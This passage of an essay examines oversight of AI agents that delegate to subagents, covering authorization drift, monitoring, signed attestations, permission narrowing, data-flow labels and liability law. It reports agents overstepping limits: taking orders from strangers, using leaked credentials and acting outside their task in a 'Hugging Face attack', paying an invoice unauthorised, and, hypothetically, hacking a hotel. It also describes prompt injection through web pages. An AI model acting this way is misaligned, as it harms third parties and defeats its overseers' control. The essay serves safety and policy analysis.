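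The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* is more specific. The model and the user must share an understanding of which goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. The model needs explicit authorisation for a list of high-risk activities that includes starting subagents, hacking and deception. If it delegates, it must ensure that its subagents, any third parties and *their* subagents all "operate under the same scope and respect any subsequent changes, including stop-work requests". This is close to the fourth requirement of Soares and colleagues, but written as an instruction instead of a utility function. OpenAI also counts delegation itself as a side effect, and tells the model to consider whether a tool, and whoever is at the other end of it, can be trusted.

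Part of this rule may be impossible to follow. A model can pass the user's limits on to a travel company's booking agent, but it can't *ensure* that the agent respects them or stops when told to. Read strictly, the rule would forbid many ordinary uses of outside services.

Models also don't always follow the rules they have. OpenAI says its released models do not yet fully reflect the document. Under the document, text that arrives through tools has no authority of its own, but agents in the Hugging Face attack accepted assignments, and even permission to go ahead, from strangers on a message board.

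### Do orchestrators pass on the user's limits?

*MasDrift* (August 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether a user's limits still apply when agents delegate ordinary work. None of the agents is malicious and nobody has planted false instructions, so any failure comes from how the agents split up, reword and hand over the task. The benchmark defines "authorization drift" as the weakening or loss of a limit before the task reaches the agent that carries it out. This includes cases where an agent wrongly assumes that someone has already given approval.

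For instance, a user might ask for an invoice to be prepared but not paid. The orchestrator tells a subagent to "handle the invoice", and the subagent finds everything ready and pays it. Under the principle behind *MasDrift*, neither the invoice being ready nor other agents' agreement counts as the user's permission.

*MasDrift* traced 90,000 runs and found that unauthorised actions increased non-linearly with the depth of the hierarchy, according to a summary on Daniel Vaughan's website. Even small losses compound with each handover. If each handover had an independent 95% chance of preserving a limit, the limit would survive three handovers about 86% of the time (0.95³).

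A subagent that never received the limit could truthfully report that it broke no rules. The orchestrator can help more, because its context contains both the user's request and the task message it wrote. Before the subagent starts work, overseers could ask the orchestrator which of the user's limits it left out of that message.

Orchestrators have also been bad at rejecting unsuitable delegates. In tests by Mao and colleagues, they often acted on a risky subagent's response even after another subagent contradicted it. The contradiction was already in their context, so more information might not have helped.

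### How much do good intentions help?

An orchestrator that means well and expects its subagent to delete the backup will stop the subagent. If it knows only that subagents sometimes delete the wrong files, it can still copy the folder before delegating. Suppose that making the copy reduces the value of the task by 1 and that the records are worth 2,000, as before. The copy is worth making if the chance of losing the records is above 1 in 2,000, or 0.05%, so the orchestrator doesn't need to know whether the true rate is 2% or 6%. Delegating after making the copy is worth about 29, compared with 10 for clearing the folder by hand.

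An orchestrator needs better knowledge of the rate of harm to decide whether to take a more expensive precaution. If having a person check every deletion costs 50, the check is worthwhile at a rate of 6%, where the expected loss is 120, but not at 2%, where it is 40. The orchestrator may not be able to tell which rate is correct from returned reports alone, and wanting to do the right thing doesn't help it find out.

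Good intentions help least with dangers that the model has never considered. The assistant that sent the invoice, for example, had no particular reason to suspect its email tool. If three orchestrators each make one of the hospital bookings, the operating theatres can lose power even if all three are careful and well-meaning.

The delegate's good intentions may matter more than the orchestrator's, because the delegate is the one that sees the facts. A subagent that opens the folder and sees the only copy of the customer records can stop and ask. It is more likely to ask if the orchestrator has told it what the user cares about, so there is good reason to train models to pass on limits in full. But an orchestrator can't give good intentions to a stranger's tool, a travel company's agent or a courier. It can choose them carefully, tell them less and check their work, and technical limits on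 what they can access don't depend on anyone's intentions.

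## Can oversight follow the chain of delegation instead?

A subagent that lacks permission to delete a backup can't delete it, regardless of what it intends or what its orchestrator knows. Overseers can build other safeguards of this kind into the chain, such as checks on each piece of work, records of who asked whom to do what, and rules about who pays for damage. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind (2026), proposes a framework that combines many of these safeguards. The paper reports no experiments, and much of the framework depends on features that common agent software lacks.

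### Choosing a delegate and dividing the work

Under the framework, a model or person delegating work first assesses the candidates. The assessment covers each candidate's record and its current state, including its remaining budget, how full its context is and which delegates of its own it is using. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reputation, the public record of an agent's past work, from trust, one party's private judgment that the agent is good enough for a particular job. Agents could inflate their reputations by accepting only easy jobs, so the paper suggests signed credentials for specific skills. Agents that have earned little trust would face spending caps and close supervision, and those with better records would get more freedom.

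That could fail if a delegate's behavior changes. The email tool had 15 good versions before version 1.0.16 started copying every message, so a reputation system might have relaxed its restrictions on the tool just before that release.

The next step is "contract-first decomposition", which allows a task to be delegated only if someone can check the result precisely. If the result would be too subjective, expensive or complicated to check, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each piece can be checked with an available test, such as a set of automated tests for code. The two sides agree beforehand what evidence the delegate must supply, and a delegate that can't supply it has to decline the task.

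These checks show whether each delegate did what the specification asked. A subagent told to free 50 gigabytes would pass even if it deleted the backup to do so, unless the specification also protected the backup. All three hospital bookings would pass too, because a check can easily confirm, for example, that the generator's service is booked for Saturday. Although splitting work into small pieces makes each one easier to check, it obscures their combined effect. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can exploit this. Someone therefore also has to check the combined plan.

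### Monitoring and signed reports

Overseers can either check only the final result or follow the work as it happens. To follow it, they can ask the delegate for updates or look for its effects in shared files. If they have access, they can also read its reasoning, though the authors caution that written reasoning doesn't always match what a model is computing. The authors recommend closer monitoring for long or critical tasks. If a reversible step fails, the software can reassign it to another delegate. If an irreversible, high-stakes step fails, the work should stop at once or go to a person.

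Some delegates handle private data that they can't share. They could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a program produced a certain result from some data without revealing the data. But the proof shows only that the program ran as written. Version 1.0.16 of the email tool also ran as written, so someone would have had to read its code first to find the problem.

Monitoring gets harder further down the chain. Suppose A delegates to B, which passes part of the work to C. A may have no contract with C, and B may not want to reveal its suppliers. The paper proposes that B check C's work and write a short report stating, for example, that the subtask is complete, scored 0.87 for quality and used five hours of processor time. B cryptographically signs this report, which is then called an attestation, and sends it to A. A then checks both B's own work and the attestations.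 In effect, A monitors how well B monitors C. An independent body could also certify B's methods.

The signature proves who vouched for the report and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the report is complete. If B measured only the free space on the server, A will receive a genuine signature on a report that leaves out the deleted backup. Attestations are more useful after the harm, when B can't deny what it vouched for. They also need software support. Tomašev and colleagues point out that A2A, Google's format for agents that hand tasks to one another, has no standard place for a chain of signatures and treats a task as complete once it is marked complete, without further checks.

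This checking takes time and money, so the authors would exempt small, low-risk tasks. They worry that agents competing on price would skip the checks for risky tasks too, and want rules that make some checks compulsory, such as those on financial transactions. They also warn that people who receive too many requests for approval will start approving them by habit.

### Passing responsibility back up

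Responsibility follows the same route as the attestations. If C's mistake costs A money, A claims it from B, and B can then claim it from C. B can't excuse itself by blaming C, so it has a reason to choose its subcontractors carefully.

In a long chain, the user may not know who did the work. The framework therefore includes "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything that happens below it or stop and ask the user for fresh authority. Neither option requires anyone to foresee the particular harm.

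Delegates would make their promises credible by depositing a bond, which they lose if someone successfully challenges their work. In a sample bid in the paper, an agent offers to do a job for $5.00 with a bond of $0.50. Suppose its owner can save $0.10 by skipping a safety check, someone would notice 10% of the time, and the bond is all the owner would lose. The expected penalty is 0.1 × $0.50 = $0.05, so the owner gains by skipping the check. The bond would have to exceed $1.00 to remove that incentive. A bond also gives little protection to strangers, who may not know that the contract exists and may have no right to challenge the work.

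### A travel agent with $500

Suppose a user gives an AI travel agent $500 for a trip to Lisbon. It hires a booking subagent to find a flight, and the subagent calls a payment tool. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each party pass on only the permissions that the next one needs:

| Party | What it may do |
|---|---|
| Travel agent | Spend up to $500 on a trip to Lisbon from 3 to 5 March |
| Booking subagent | Spend up to $350 on a return flight for those dates, within the next hour |
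| Payment tool | Charge $320 once, to one named airline |

If *P*₀, *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the sets of actions that the three may take, then *P*₀ ⊇ *P*₁ ⊇ *P*₂. One way to enforce this is with macaroons, digital permission slips that Birgisson and colleagues designed in 2014 and that Tomašev and colleagues suggest adapting. The payment company has a secret key *k* and a one-way function *H*, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The slip then works as follows:

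1. The company gives the travel agent a slip with the signature *s*₀ = *H*(*k*, *c*₀), where *c*₀ is the original permission.
2. The travel agent adds a restriction *c*₁, such as the $350 limit, and computes a new signature *s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, *c*₁). It gives the subagent both conditions and *s*₁, but not *s*₀.
3. The subagent adds its own restriction *c*₂ in the same way.
4. When the slip comes back with a request for payment, the company uses *k* to recompute the signatures, and refuses the payment if they don't match or if it breaks any condition.

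The subagent can tighten the permission without asking anyone. It can't remove the $350 limit, because it would need *s*₀ to produce a valid signature without that limit.

Making each delegated permission smaller does not by itself keep total spending within $500. The travel agent could give three subagents a limit of $350 each, and together they could spend $1,050. To prevent this, the payment company must keep a running total of all spending under the user's original permission.

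Existing protocols provide some of what oversight would need to follow a chain of delegation. AP2, a protocol for payments by AI agents that Google introduced in 2025, uses signed "mandates" that cap what an agent may spend. Tomašev and colleagues note that it has no way to check that the agent did the job, or to recover a payment. The Model Context Protocol has no built-in way to narrow a permission, so an agent that can call a tool can use all of it.

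### Tracking the data and the agents

Designers can use data-flow tracking to control what happens to the user's passport number, which a spending limit doesn't do. Software labels each piece of data with its source and permitted recipients. If *R*(*x*) is the set of permitted recipients of *x*, a message that combines *x* and *y* may go only to *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*). For example, if the passport number may go to the airline and the border authority, and the card number to the airline and the payment company, a message containing both may go only to the airline.

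The labels also help against manipulation. A web page might contain hidden text telling the subagent to pay a different company. If a label shows that the payee's name came from an untrusted page, the software can block the payment until the user confirms it.

Language models make this difficult, because anything in a model's context could have influenced its output. A cautious system would have to treat everything the subagent wrote after opening the page as untrusted, and would soon block most useful work. CaMeL, built by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, avoids this by using two models. One plans the task from the user's request alone, and the other reads untrusted material but can't call tools. In a benchmark of AI assistants, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. This is encouraging, but the benchmark tested single assistants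 with tools, not chains that run through several companies. Labels would carry over between companies only if the companies used compatible software and trusted each other's labels.

Identity records help people trace harm afterwards. Each agent has its own identifier and signs its messages, so the record of the $320 charge can lead from the payment tool to the subagent, the travel agent and finally the user. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a 2020 standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, can already record such a chain. But services that follow the standard must ignore the earlier agents in the chain when they decide whether to allow a request, so they can't refuse one because of a suspicious agent two steps back.

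The three methods would deal with different problems in the Lisbon booking:

| What goes wrong | Shrinking permissions | Data-flow tracking | Identity records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subagent tries to buy a $900 ticket | Block it | No effect | Show which agent tried |
| A web page tricks the subagent into paying another company $300 | Block it if the permission names the airline | Block it, because the payee came from an untrusted page | Show which agent paid |
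| The subagent sends the passport number to an advertiser | Block it only if the permission restricts whom it can contact | Block it | Show which agent sent it |
| The subagent buys a $340 ticket that the user can't change or refund | Allow it unless the user ruled this out | No effect | Show which agent chose the ticket |
| The airline's own software leaks the passport number | No effect | No effect, because the airline was allowed to have it | Show only that the airline received it |

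The fourth problem arises because nobody specified that the ticket had to be refundable. The fifth resembles the email tool case, and the best defence is to give the airline no more data than it needs. Narrowing permissions at each step also limits only the access that is passed down the chain. In the Hugging Face attack, agents found working credentials that had leaked online. Narrower permissions from OpenAI would not have changed what the agents could do at Hugging Face with those credentials, and a record of the credentials' use might have identified their rightful owner instead of the agents. To stop that attack, OpenAI would have had to cut off the agents' route to the outside world, which it had tried and failed to do.

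### Liability without knowledge

Suppose the booking subagent breaks into a hotel's computers to get a lower price. The hotel has no contract with anyone in the chain, so the responsibility that Tomašev and colleagues pass from contract to contract doesn't extend to it. The hotel would have to rely on tort law, which covers harm whether or not there is a contract.

Tort law can make someone pay for harm they knew nothing about. The clearest case is the rule in agency law that an employer is liable for wrongs employees commit in the course of their work. If a courier carelessly hits a cyclist during a delivery, the cyclist can sue the courier company even if it hired carefully and trained its drivers well. Unlike the collective knowledge doctrine, which pools what employees know, this rule doesn't require the employer to have known anything. But the employee must still have committed a wrong,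 and some wrongs, such as fraud, require knowledge.

The rule can also cover a chain of delegation. If a principal authorises an agent to appoint a subagent, the subagent acts for the principal too, and the agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. However, a principal is usually not liable for physical harm caused by an independent contractor, who decides how to do the work, except in some cases involving especially dangerous activities.

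Software doesn't fit these rules well. A legal agent is a person or an organisation, and American agency law has traditionally treated a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. If the booking subagent is a tool, it can't commit a wrong that its user is automatically liable for, so the hotel may have to prove that some person or company was careless. Courts would also have to decide what counts as the course of an AI agent's work. Employees who go off on business of their own are usually acting outside the course of their work. The Hugging Face attackers often wrote that they were acting outside their task, but they were still trying to pass the test OpenAI had set them.

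The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* describes a related problem for anyone who wants AI agents to obey the law. Courts generally can't judge whether an act was legal unless the actor has some legal status, and AI systems have none. The institute proposes giving AI agents legal duties without any rights. A court could then find that an agent had broken the law, as it can with a person. That would help establish that a wrong had occurred, but someone else would still have to pay for it.

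Courts can often hold a company liable for what its software does without deciding the software's legal status. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The chain of delegation was easy to follow in this case because the chatbot was on the company's own website and the customer knew whom to sue.

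### Duties along the supply chain in Europe

The EU AI Act gives companies duties according to their role, before any harm occurs. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system professionally. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the Act divides the work roughly as follows:

- The provider must manage risks, document the system, and design it so that it keeps logs and people can oversee it.
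- The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months.
- A company that supplies the provider with tools, components or services must agree in writing to give it the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are mostly exempt.
- A company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or adapts an ordinary system to a high-risk use.

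These duties have not yet taken effect, and an agent that books flights would probably not count as high-risk anyway. Companies that develop general-purpose models already have separate duties. They must give documentation to the businesses that build on their models, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks.

The written agreements depend on the provider knowing its suppliers in advance. An AI agent that finds a new booking service while it works may create a link that no agreement covers. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that the risks of AI arise during development as well as use, and that developers' practices are often opaque. The Hugging Face attack and Claude's publication of a package on PyPI both happened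 during tests.

The Act mainly lets regulators supervise and fine companies, and does not itself give victims a right to compensation. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for victims to sue, but the European Commission withdrew it. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps this left and the case for a new proposal in an October interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm from defective software without proving fault, for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It could help someone injured by a faulty agent, but not someone who only lost money on a bad booking.

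### Proposals in the United States

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would go further. It would set federal safety requirements for frontier models, with civil penalties, and let states adopt stronger requirements (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the bill on 19 November, and the sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December (Targeted News Service).

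According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Such a rule suits delegation because the victim would not have to show that the developer intended or foresaw the harm. It could be harder to apply when one company's orchestrator delegates to an agent that runs on another company's model. A court might then have to decide whose model took the action, and identity records would help it do so.

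The draft is not law. Most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed, although the government could order emergency halts almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay its biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. A separate draft from another Democrat, Lori Trahan, addresses liability for AI agents directly. Her CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties harmed by AI agents to sue the agents' developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

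Campaigners disagree more about who should share liability with developers than about whether developers should be liable. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted two model laws for US states. One would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. According to the group's summary, this law would exempt deployers, toolmakers and users (Future of Life Institute, 2026). A developer that releases its model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving later versions of the model. The other law would treat the AI model as a product (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Developers, distributors and deployers could each have to pay a victim in full, and would then divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm.

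Both laws would cancel contracts that force other businesses to take on a frontier developer's liability. The framework of Tomašev and colleagues relies on contracts to pass responsibility along the chain, but a powerful developer could use the same contracts to pass it to whoever has the least bargaining power. Tomašev and colleagues do warn against one form of this, in which a company puts a person into the chain to take the blame without giving them real control.

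### Does liability come too late?

One objection is that liability compensates for harm instead of preventing it. Compensation would not bring back the hospital's patients or the deleted records, and a large enough catastrophe could leave nobody able to pay it or claim it.

The usual reply is that companies change what they release when they expect to pay for the damage it does. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that the prospect of court judgments and costly settlements can push AI developers towards safer practices. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $10 million and would remove a 1% chance of its agents doing $2 billion of damage. The expected damage is $20 million, so a developer that must pay for the damage will install the safeguard. The developer doesn't need to know which agent would do the damage or how. If it can't find a safeguard that works, it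 might limit what its agents can do or delay the release.

This works less well if the victims have to prove negligence, since the company usually holds the relevant records. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Weil (2024) argues that the creators of frontier models should be strictly liable for the harm their models cause. But strict liability does not help if the developer can't pay. If the company in the example has only $500 million, its expected loss is at most 1% of that, or $5 million, so it saves money by leaving out the $10 million safeguard. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan examines how insolvency affects companies' incentives in this way. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by making developers buy insurance, because an insurer that has to cover the full $2 billion has a reason to insist on the safeguard.

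Liability could also help show how often delegates do harm, which orchestrators can't learn from returned reports alone. Victims can often see the harm, and if they can sue, the number of claims gives the developer a rough idea of the rate. But they first have to notice the harm and trace it to the right agent. Someone whose emails a tool has secretly copied may never find out.
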